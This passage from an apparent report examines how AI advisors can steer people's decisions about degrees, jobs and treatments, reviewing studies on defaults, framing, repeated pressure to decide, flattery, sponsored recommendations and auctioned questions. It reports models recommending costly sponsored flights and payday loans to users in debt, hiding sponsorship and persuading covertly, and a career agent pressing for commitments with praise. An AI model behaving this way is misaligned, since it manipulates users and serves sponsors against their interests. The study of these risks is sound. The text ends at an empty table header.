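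Telling patients about the default afterwards made almost no difference. A researcher phoned the patients in the 2013 study, explained how the forms differed, read back their choices and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 who had returned forms wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a decision about treatment. Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about such care. The patients may also have been reluctant to start again after finding two witnesses and signing a legal document. Either way, an advisor can't rely on disclosing a default after the user has chosen.

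The forms changed what patients asked for, but the larger trial found no difference in how long patients spent out of hospital, their quality of life or where they died. Forms may affect outcomes more for school applicants, because an assignment system carries out whatever the form contains. A tool that ticks the box for accepting reassignment to another major could determine what someone studies for four years.

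A chatbot can set a default just by saying "I'll build your plan around Xi'an unless you'd like something else", which has much the same effect as a pre-ticked box. The order of the options also matters. Halpern and colleagues note that people tend to choose the option at the top of a list, and that Five Wishes, a widely used American advance directive, always lists life support first. Their own forms listed the preselected option first, so part of the effect they measured may come from its position.

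The wording of an accurate figure can also affect what people choose. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 in 100 patients survive the operation, and others that 10 in 100 die. No one dies during radiotherapy, but fewer patients are alive after five years than with surgery. Only 18% chose radiotherapy when they read about survival, compared with 44% when they read about deaths. Doctors were as susceptible as patients. The choice was imaginary, though, and when Cochrane reviewed the framing of health messages in 2011, it found little if any consistent effect on what people actually did. Framing is therefore a weaker reason for concern than defaults, but an advisor can easily avoid it by giving both figures.

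### Counsellors with nothing to sell

Human advisors who earn nothing from a student's choice still affect where she ends up. Many Massachusetts high schools assign students to counsellors by surname (Mulhern, 2020), so a student called Adams and one called Young may get different counsellors for reasons unrelated to their grades or ambitions.

In *Beyond Teachers* (2023), Mulhern found that counsellors differ substantially in how many of their students finish school and go to college, and in how selective those colleges are. The differences are about as large as those between teachers. Chalkbeat's *It's not just teachers* (2019) reported, based on an earlier version of the research, that a very good counsellor raised low-income students' graduation rate by 3.4 percentage points and their college enrolment by 2.9. Counsellors with more experience did no better than new ones.

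Counsellors' influence is probably mostly help rather than steering, since Mulhern found that they mainly affect students by giving them information and assistance. A student who enrols because someone explained a financial-aid form has lost nothing. But we can't tell from the college a student attends whether her counsellor described the alternatives fairly, and some counsellors may just mention the colleges they know best.

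A counsellor's habits affect only her own students, and a colleague with the opposite habits may balance them out. A popular chatbot could have the same habit with every user, so if it slightly favours large cities, the effect could be visible in a whole country's applications even if no single user notices it.

### Asking for a decision again and again

An advisor can also steer people by pressing them to choose before they are ready. In two studies by Serena Soh and colleagues, young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the others answered nearly identical questions in a written journal. The first study had 165 students. The second recruited 277 people from across the United States, and 224 completed it.

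In the second study, people who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and had more doubts than those who had kept a journal. The differences were small (0.04 to 0.08 in standardised units). But the agent's users were also slightly more flexible about their careers, and a month later they had explored a wider range of them. A little more doubt may help someone with a poor plan, although the programme was meant to help people commit.

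In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) analysed all 17,930 messages from the two studies for nine things the agent might do, such as asking open questions, giving praise, challenging a plan or demanding a decision. Two people coded a sample, and LLMs that agreed well with them coded the rest.

The programme required decisions from everyone, but the journal included only one prompt for each decision, while the agent often asked again. In one exchange, the agent asked whether a participant would do better to seek advice or apply for many jobs. The participant wanted to combine the two. The agent agreed that this made sense, then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would ask for advice, maybe next week.

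In the second study, participants answered about 15% of these demands without making a decision. The agent almost always repeated the demand, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. These commitments were the weakest in the conversations, averaging 3.8 on a five-point scale of how certain they sounded, about half a point below the others.

People who received more demands to decide had more doubts at the end. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the number of demands was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. This association held after Nepal and colleagues controlled for participants' initial doubts, age and gender, and, in further checks, for how much they had written. It was the only one of 32 such associations that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

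However, the researchers didn't assign the demands at random. An indecisive person will prompt more repeated questions and may end up with more doubts, whatever the agent does. Measuring doubt at the start removes only part of this problem. The smaller first study found a link in the same direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Nepal and colleagues had also predicted that people who faced more demands would list more possible careers and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but the results supported neither prediction. Pressure to decide is a plausible cause of the doubts, but a trial would have to vary the number of demands at random to establish whether it is.

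The agent gave praise or reassurance in 52% of its messages, even though its instructions told it not to be overly agreeable. Some participants received this in a quarter of the agent's messages and others in almost three quarters, but those who received more did no worse on any outcome. This doesn't show that all flattery is harmless, since the researchers couldn't judge whether the agent was endorsing bad career plans. The agent also included praise in 45% of its demands for a decision, and sometimes endorsed an option while asking the participant to pick one.

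### How far a conversation moves people

The evidence so far, including the largest study, might at first suggest that AI advisors can easily change people's choices. In that study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice.

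But 59.5% of a control group that talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. It seems many people will say they followed almost any suggestion. Nobody checked what they had actually done, and some would have done it anyway, as when someone advised to update their CV was already planning to.

More worryingly, people in the study were about as likely to follow advice with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences as trivial advice, and more than 60% said they had followed the high-stakes kind. For career advice overall, the figure was 65%. When the chatbot had personal information about the user, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, so the effect of flattery is still an open question. Two to three weeks later, people who had received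 personal advice felt no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

People do reject some advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it gave poor reasons. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), even advice that people admired had no detectable effect on how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The 572 participants included those who acted as human advisors.

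People found the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. It also flattered them more, affirming what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a drop of a few pounds, but it makes a large effect unlikely.

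The AI may have had little effect because it adapted to the person it was advising. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors. People's initial plans also strongly predicted what they finally gave. Most of them probably knew roughly how generous they wanted to be, whereas a student choosing between two unfamiliar cities may have no initial preference.

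Advisors may have more influence when they introduce an option or make one more vivid. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 named a decision they were facing and two options. Most then talked to an AI version of themselves 30 years older that had an aged face and a copy of their voice, and that described how one option had turned out.

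About 18% of people who met only the future self from their first option switched to that option, compared with 8% of a control group who thought about the decision alone. For the second option, the figures were 15% and 5%. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as significant. The evidence is clearer for people who met both future selves, 34% of whom changed their minds, compared with 11% of the control group.

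In another group, the system also suggested a third option, which for someone torn between medicine and engineering might be becoming a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people in this group chose the new option, while only one of the 37 in the control group switched to an alternative of their own. This may be help more than steering, since the system based its suggestion on the person's goals and the control group never saw a suggestion. But the designers had every future self describe a life that turned out well. A future self who regretted medical school might have led to different choices. Meeting two optimistic future selves treats both options equally, but leaves out how either could turn out badly. The study also measured what people said they would choose, minutes after the conversation.

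An advisor can change how people weigh a decision without favouring any option. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise on real people's dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner preferred to live. Three quarters of the participants discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help with the reasoning without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

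Afterwards, everyone rated how much they resembled the people in a set of short descriptions. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals, such as success, relative to social ones, such as looking after others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6, and all three models moved people in the same direction. The shift had almost vanished by the next task, which didn't involve AI.

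Rahman and colleagues didn't score which side participants' advice favoured, so the shift in priorities may not have changed their recommendations. Participants were also advising strangers, and might be harder to sway when making decisions about their own lives. But even a brief shift could matter just before a decision. Someone who talks through a job offer with a chatbot and accepts it five minutes later would be deciding with those temporary priorities.

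A trial of an AI career coach helps explain why a request from a chatbot may feel different from the same request on a form. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with the AI coach, with a written questionnaire or with no support, and analyzed 323 of them. After two weeks, the coached group had made more progress than the group with no support, averaging 3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group, which averaged 3.34.

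The coached group felt more accountable to someone for their progress, but their goals didn't fit their own interests and values any better than the other groups' goals fit theirs. Feeling accountable is useful to someone who has already decided to apply for a promotion, but it could make it harder for someone who is still unsure to tell the chatbot so.

Together, the experiments suggest that an advisor has the most influence when the person has no firm view and the advisor supplies something close to an answer, such as a marked option or a new career. The donors already had a plan and mostly kept to it. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has varied how firm people's views were. If it is right, the risk of steering is highest for first-time decisions about degrees and treatments, where people most need an advisor's help.

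### Rules for balanced questions

Rules for balanced questions should be ones that someone can check against a transcript, which is hard to do with an instruction to be neutral. Nepal and colleagues found that the career agent mostly followed rules that could be checked by counting, such as keeping its replies to two sentences, but largely ignored rules about its manner. It challenged people in about 1% of its messages whether or not its instructions told it to ask gently challenging questions. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer can only find out by counting how often they do so.

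Suppose again that Zhang Qi's son is choosing between programmes in Shenzhen and Xi'an. The advisor should begin with an open question, such as what he would want from an ordinary week at university, because any list of attributes will suggest what he ought to care about. It should also record his priorities before it discusses the two cities. If they change during the conversation, it can then show him both sets and ask which one he stands by.

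Next, the advisor should find the main advantage of each option and ask him to compare those. If Xi'an is cheaper and Shenzhen has more technology companies nearby, the advisor could ask which matters more to him. Asking whether he cares more about technology companies or a pleasant campus would be a poor start if the campuses are equally pleasant. A checker can list the differences between the options and see which differences the advisor never asked about.

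Asking the same number of questions about each option doesn't guarantee balance, since three questions about rent can't make up for a missing question about teaching. The advisor also can't ask about everything. It should leave out the questions whose answers are least likely to change the recommendation, and tell the user which topics it skipped so that the user can say if one of them matters.

The advisor should not preselect an option on a form or in a plan. It should order the list by something the user has chosen, such as cost or distance, or shuffle it, and tell him which it did. If it adds a university he hadn't considered, it should explain why that university fits what he has said and describe its drawbacks in as much detail as those of the others. An advisor that never added options would leave his family with the universities near home, the only ones they knew.

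The advisor should give the same kind of figures for each option, over the same period. If it reports that 85 in 100 graduates of one programme found work within a year, it should add that 15 did not, and give both numbers for the other programme. For treatments, it should give the numbers who survive and who die, or who improve and who don't.

The advisor should ask for a decision only once unless the user returns to it or new information arrives. It should accept "both", "neither" and "I don't know yet" as answers. Nepal and colleagues also suggest barring praise from any message that asks for a decision, a rule that is easy to check.

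A real deadline is relevant, so the advisor should mention it and explain what happens if the student misses it. If the application closes on Friday, the advisor should tell him on Monday, without adding that most students have already made up their minds.

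## Handling advisors paid by a school, employer or seller

Users have less reason to expect balanced questions from an advisor that earns more when they make a particular choice. A university may pay a commission for each student who enrols, an employer may pay a careers site for each hire, and a clinic may earn more when a patient agrees to surgery. Economists have studied how such payments affect human advisors, and in 2026 several groups ran similar tests on LLMs.

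### Human advisors with a stake in the choice

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as ordinary clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some said they were chasing recent high returns, a habit that tends to generate fees. Others already had a well-diversified set of low-fee index funds. The advisers often encouraged the return-chasing, and they pushed even the clients with index funds towards actively managed funds with higher fees. Some advisers may have sincerely believed that the expensive funds were better, so we can't tell from these visits how much of their advice was due to how they were paid.

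A change in doctors' fees gives cleaner evidence. In 1997, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, merged many of its payment regions, which raised fees in some places and lowered them in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery, which often depend most on what the patient wants, responded much more than less discretionary ones.

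The evidence on student recruiters is weaker. The United States bars colleges that receive federal student aid from paying recruiters by the number of students they enrol, but allows this for recruiting foreign students abroad. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent undercover applicants to 15 for-profit colleges and reported deceptive or otherwise questionable statements at all 15. It did not test colleges whose recruiters had nothing to gain, so it couldn't separate the effect of pay from the effects of other differences between colleges.

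### Why competition and caution only partly help

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani model an adviser who cares about earning commissions but also about giving suitable advice, perhaps because of his reputation.

Suppose a recruiter recommends one of two universities, A or B, to each student. Exactly one of them suits her, and *q* is the chance that it is A. Sending her to the right one is worth £1,000 to him in reputation and peace of mind. A pays him £400 per student and B pays nothing. He recommends A if

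1,000*q* + 400 > 1,000(1 − *q*)

which means whenever *q* is above 0.3. Without the commission, he would recommend A only when *q* was above 0.5. If every value of *q* is equally common, one student in five now goes to A although B was the better bet.

A student who knows all this should still follow his advice. If he recommends A, it suits her 65% of the time, and if he recommends B, it suits her 85% of the time. Overall, she makes the right choice 71% of the time, compared with 75% under an unpaid recruiter and 50% without advice. She should put more trust in a recommendation that earns him nothing, but she still can't tell whether she is the one in five.

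Competition can restore the balance between A and B. If B also pays £400, the cutoff returns to 0.5. But both universities then have to recover the money, probably from fees, and a third university that pays nothing is at the same disadvantage B was. The index funds in Boston were in much the same position.

Clients who don't suspect that an adviser is biased do worse. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) shows that sellers can charge these clients high prices and use part of the money to pay the adviser. Competition reduces this exploitation, but sellers gain little from teaching clients to be suspicious.

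### What models do for a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The model then chose between recommending a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. All the customers were simulated.

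On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A user who mentions her father's job for context may therefore change the advice she gets.

When the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored flight. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of these mentions. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so a check for factual errors would not have caught the missing disclosures.

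The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the test shows only that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. Both points are fair, since the test doesn't show whether any live chatbot has such instructions, and some customers would pay more for a better airline.

The objection works less well for another part of the study, in which the customer was in financial trouble and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". It's hard to see how a model could think this condition was met. Yet nine of the ten models Wu and colleagues tested on this recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. The exception, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did, so a model can be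 given a sponsor's instruction and still refuse to apply it where it would hurt someone.

In a similar test involving students, the user asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model solved the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsor in 47% of its answers, while GPT-5.1 never did.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on 12 models, including ten open models that Wu's group hadn't included. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average when one AI model graded the answers, and 65% and 71% when two others graded the same replies. The result for payday lenders doesn't depend on a grader, because the researchers searched for the lenders' names and a few related phrases. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and GPT-3.5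 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of theirs.

The size of the commission hardly mattered in these tests. When Maier and colleagues raised it from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by about 80 points. The imaginary recruiter's cutoff moves with every extra pound, but the model receives no money and mostly reacts to whether it has a sponsor. A cap on commissions could still help, because the company that writes the model's instructions is paid the commission and would gain less from writing them.

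The party a model is told it works for can also affect its recommendations. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, varied the party an AI shopping agent was assigned to, and report that the assigned role induces a bias towards sponsored products. Telling a model to be on the user's side doesn't reliably remove this bias. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended more, often over 90%. Newer models may do better or worse.

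### What a paid chatbot does to people's choices

The best evidence on people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of over 5,000. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

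| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

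The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Most participants noticed no bias, and they scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing it to persuade did, and the instruction worked about equally well with all five models. The models praised sponsored books, but the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice differed more in how the model described the other books, either with caveats or in a short, flat description. The study didn't vary these techniques separately, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that users should notice how a chatbot describes the alternatives. If a chatbot writes four sentences about one university's strengths and one perfunctory line about another, a student might ask what is good about the second.

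Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, participants in the three persuasion conditions became about 5 percentage points less likely to keep theirs. Salvi and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the chatbot had produced real conviction. It seems at least as likely to me that participants didn't care much which book they had, since most preferred a dollar to the one they had just picked.

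### Advice that is off by a constant amount

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) looks at exaggeration in a more abstract setting. It uses the cheap-talk model from the physiotherapy example with the roles reversed, so that the advisor knows the right answer and wants the listener to choose something higher. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote 39,569 messages. A statistical program played the listener, so no people took part here either.

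In theory, such an advisor should give only vague answers, because the listener won't believe precise ones. The models instead gave the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of that sum. On the 20-session scale, a clinic's advisor with a bias of 0.12 would tell a patient who needs 10 sessions that she needs about 12.4. Asking the models to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

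Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe this as revealing too much, since a listener who knows the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the truth. Their program could do that because it had learned from many messages with the same bias. A patient gets only one number and doesn't know that 2.4 of the sessions were added for the clinic's benefit, so she can't correct it.

### What carries over to schools, jobs and treatments

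These experiments covered flights, loans, study tools, eBooks and an abstract number. None involved a sponsored degree, job or treatment, and only the eBook study measured what people chose.

Steering may be more common in bigger decisions. A traveller can see that one flight costs twice as much as the other, but a student comparing two psychology degrees has no single figure that would reveal the steering. She may never have chosen a degree before, and people seem easiest to move when they have no firm view. The payments can also be much larger. If a university pays 15% of a first-year fee of £20,000, the site earns £3,000 from one enrolment.

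There are also reasons to expect paid advisors to have less influence over these choices. Students take weeks to choose a degree, and parents, teachers and the university's open day also influence them. A surgeon has to agree to perform a knee replacement, whatever a chatbot recommends. But if the surgeon sees only patients who have already decided on surgery, the surgeon may have little to correct.

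The 61% from the eBook study can't be used as a forecast for degrees, but the models' behavior is at least a warning. Several widely used models served a sponsor against the interests of a person in debt, and I can think of no reason why they would have behaved better if the sponsor had been selling an expensive master's course.

### Auctions for the advisor's questions

A sponsor can also pay for a question. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) work out how a platform might sell such questions. Two of them work at Google Research and the third is partly based there, though they say the paper doesn't describe their employers' plans. The search company Perplexity has already experimented with sponsored follow-up questions.

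In their example, someone asks about running shoes. She is equally likely to run on trails or roads, and equally likely to be a beginner or experienced. One advertiser sells trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Its ad leads to a sale with 90% of experienced trail runners, 30% of beginners on trails and no road runners. The other sells road shoes and values a sale at $30. Its ad leads to a sale with 80% of beginners on roads, 40% of experienced road runners and no trail runners.

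If the platform asks nothing, the trail ad is worth $15 on average and the road ad $9, so it shows the trail ad. If it first asks whether she wants trail shoes, it can show the trail ad after a yes, when it is worth $30, and the road ad after a no, when that is worth $18. The average is $24. Asking whether she is an experienced trail runner gives

¼ × 45 + ¾ × 12 = $20.25

so the platform should ask about trails.

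This is the same calculation that justified asking about Fay's parents, except that it counts the advertisers' gain instead of the user's. The two coincide for the runner, who wants to see the right kind of shoe, but they may not for a student. Suppose she cares most about small seminars, but two universities bidding for her enrolment will pay the same whatever she thinks of seminars. Asking about seminars then adds no value to the auction, so the advisor won't ask. Bhawalkar and colleagues measure welfare by the advertisers' value alone, so an auction can be perfectly efficient in their sense even if it leaves out what she cares about most.

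A platform can sell the question and the ad in one auction or two. In a joint auction, each advertiser reports once what a sale is worth to it, and the platform picks the question and the ad together. Each advertiser pays for what its bid costs the others, including any effect on the choice of question, and none can gain by misreporting its value. Auctioning the question first and the ad afterwards can be worse by any margin, because advertisers bid on a question according to the profit they expect later. If a question would reveal a customer worth $50 to each of two rivals, they will bid the price of the ad up to $50 and make no profit, so neither will pay to have the question asked.

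The more important decision for users is whether to let sponsors pay for an advisor's questions at all. The paper notes that most popular search engines have policies against letting commercial interests shape the searches they suggest, with some exceptions. A similar rule would suit advisors on degrees and treatments, because a paid question is harder for users to notice than an ad.

### What the chatbot companies promise

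OpenAI announced a test of ads for American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026). It said that ads would be labelled, separate from ChatGPT's answers and have no influence on them, and that advertisers wouldn't see conversations. It also said it wouldn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, or place ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

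According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of its search results, in May 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers or place products in them.

OpenAI's rules would keep ads away from the gardener's questions about her knee and from most users of its planner for high school students. But OpenAI didn't name education or jobs as sensitive topics, so a student who has turned 18, or a father using his own account for his son, could see a university ad next to a conversation about where to apply.

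A company can also change its mind. Salvi and colleagues point out that the industry was calling ads in chatbots a "last resort" not long before it introduced them. A promise about ads in ChatGPT also doesn't cover a recruitment agency that builds its own advisor on an OpenAI model and tells it which universities pay. For schools and jobs, that may be the bigger danger, because the agency earns a commission on each placement.

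### Telling the user who pays

Disclosing the advisor's incentives is the usual remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an advisor who had seen it up close. Some advisors earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high. Advisors paid for high guesses exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the guesser knew how they were paid, suggesting about $24 on average instead of $20. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than they would have without the disclosure. Advisors may have expected the discount and made up for it, or felt less obliged to be honest with a guesser who had been warned.

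The "Sponsored" labels in the eBook experiment didn't make the models push harder in this way. Their techniques stayed almost the same, except that they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The share of sponsored choices was about 6 percentage points lower with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance.

A user still has a right to know who pays the advisor, and without knowing this she has no reason to seek a second opinion. But "we may receive a commission" leaves her to guess how much to discount the advice. It would help her more if the advisor also named the best option that pays it nothing and explained why it ranked that option lower, so that she could judge the explanation instead of the advisor's motive.

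### A duty of loyalty, or a different payer

The law could instead forbid the conflict of interest. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* points out that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house, and argues that AI agents should owe users the same duties as human agents. Existing consumer law mostly deals with false claims, omissions and identifiable ads. An article in ProMarket argues that this law is poorly suited to a chatbot that nudges people towards a more expensive T-shirt by suggesting, perhaps truthfully, that it might last longer.

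Loyalty matters more once an advisor can act. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that AI agents can do the things they suggest. An agent that fills in the application form leaves the student fewer chances to notice bias.

The company that runs an advisor should have a duty of loyalty that covers what the advisor recommends. If the law only required an instruction to put the user first, GPT-5.1 on the flight site would have complied while recommending the sponsored flight nine times out of ten. The duty would be hard to enforce in a single case, because almost any university can be defended as a choice for almost any student. A regulator would do better to compare thousands of recommendations made with and without the commission.

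Changing who pays removes the conflict more directly. Many families in China already pay for a consultant, and an AI advisor costs far less to run, so a modest fee could cover it. But if only the paid version is free of sponsors, families like Zhang Qi's will get the sponsored one. A public advisor would avoid that. Its own conflict would be milder, but it should still tell users that the ministry may want to fill empty places or cut waiting lists.

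Inderst and Ottaviani warn that banning or capping commissions can leave human advisers with too little reason to find out which product fits the client. This worry seems weaker for AI, because a chatbot can compare 300 courses for a few pence, without the boredom that could make a human adviser stop halfway.

### Keeping the sponsor out of the conversation

An operator that keeps its commissions should at least hide them from both the part of the system that asks questions and the part that makes recommendations, as well as from anyone who writes their instructions. In Li's experiment with simulated shoppers, the recommender was not given the sponsor's identity, but a questioner that had it could still tilt the recommendations when told to ask one-sided questions.

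The list of options needs the same protection. Li suggests studying what happens when a platform removes rivals before the conversation begins, which may be easier to verify than a slanted question. If a careers site includes only employers that pay it, even a neutral advisor will always recommend one of them. An outsider can detect this by checking the site's list against a public register of courses or vacancies.

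### Asking for a comparison table

Users can protect themselves to some extent. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message in the flight test.

| Request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
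| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of conversations in which the model recommended the sponsored flight. For GPT-4o, the table request worked far better than new instructions from the site to serve only the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

The table itself may have contributed little. The most successful request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked almost as well alone. A student choosing a degree can't use the rule, because she doesn't want the cheapest acceptable one. Nobody has tested a table without the rule, or tried any of these requests on the payday loans, where the user is in no condition to compare offers.

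A student can still benefit from asking the advisor for a table, provided she picks the columns. Before it recommends anything, she could ask for each university's fees, typical seminar size, share of graduates in work and whether it pays the advisor, with a source for each figure. If a cell is blank for a university that pays nothing, she could ask about that first.

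## Turning stated values into a recommendation

A comparison table shows how the options differ, but which one suits the user depends on how much she cares about each difference. An advisor can ask her good questions about this and still recommend what it would have recommended to anyone.

### Where the recommendation flips

Take the gardener again, and a neighbour with the same knee trouble who only wants to sleep through the night. Each can have a knee replacement or a course of exercise and injections. Suppose the treatments score like this out of 10, where higher is better:

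| Treatment | Pain relief | Kneeling | Ease of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Exercise and injections | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Each patient divides 100 points among the three attributes. The advisor multiplies each score by its attribute's share of the points and adds up the results.

| Patient | Points for pain, kneeling and recovery | Knee replacement | Exercise and injections |
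|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 40, 40, 20 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Neighbour | 70, 10, 20 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Exercise suits the gardener better, and surgery suits her neighbour. To find where the recommendation flips, keep recovery at 20 points, let *w* be the share that goes to pain, and give the rest to kneeling:

Knee replacement = 9*w* + 3(0.8 − *w*) + 0.8 = 6*w* + 3.2

Exercise and injections = 5*w* + 7(0.8 − *w*) + 1.6 = 7.2 − 2*w*

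The two are equal when *w* is 0.5, so surgery wins for anyone who gives pain more than 50 points.

The gardener is only 10 points away from that, and she might give pain 50 points after a bad night. The advisor should therefore tell her: "Your answers favour exercise, but not by much. If pain mattered a little more to you and kneeling a little less, surgery would come out ahead." Her neighbour would have to move 20 points, so the advisor can be more definite with him.

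A fact can also change the result. If her surgeon thinks she has a good chance of kneeling comfortably after the operation, and that raises the score from 3 to 5, the treatments tie at 6.4. She would therefore learn more by asking the surgeon about kneeling than by reconsidering her weights.

Suppose an advisor starts by assigning everyone weights of 60 for pain, 20 for kneeling and 20 for recovery. After the gardener gives her own weights, it moves a quarter of the way towards them, to 55, 25 and 20. It has taken her values into account, but it still recommends surgery, by 6.5 points to 6.1. By her own weights, surgery scores 0.8 points lower than the alternative. The advisor would have to move more than halfway towards her weights before its recommendation changed.

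### Models that acknowledge values but may not act on them

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured how much four models change their recommendations when a patient says what matters to her. The two cases came from notes on patients with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

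Each case ended with one of 13 statements. One was that the patient had expressed no preferences. The other 12 were pairs of opposing preferences on six subjects: how much say the patient wanted, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. Each model was given every combination of case and statement once, for 104 trials. It made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

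Basu then calculated two measures. The *value sensitivity index* is the size of the change in the rating, as a share of the scale's full width:

Index = |rating with the statement − rating with no preferences| ÷ 4

Eight of the statements should move the rating in an obvious direction. For example, a patient who wants the safest option should get less aggressive advice. The *directional concordance rate* is the share of those eight for which the model's rating moved as expected.

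| Model | Rating with no preferences | Mean index | Average change in points | Moved the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
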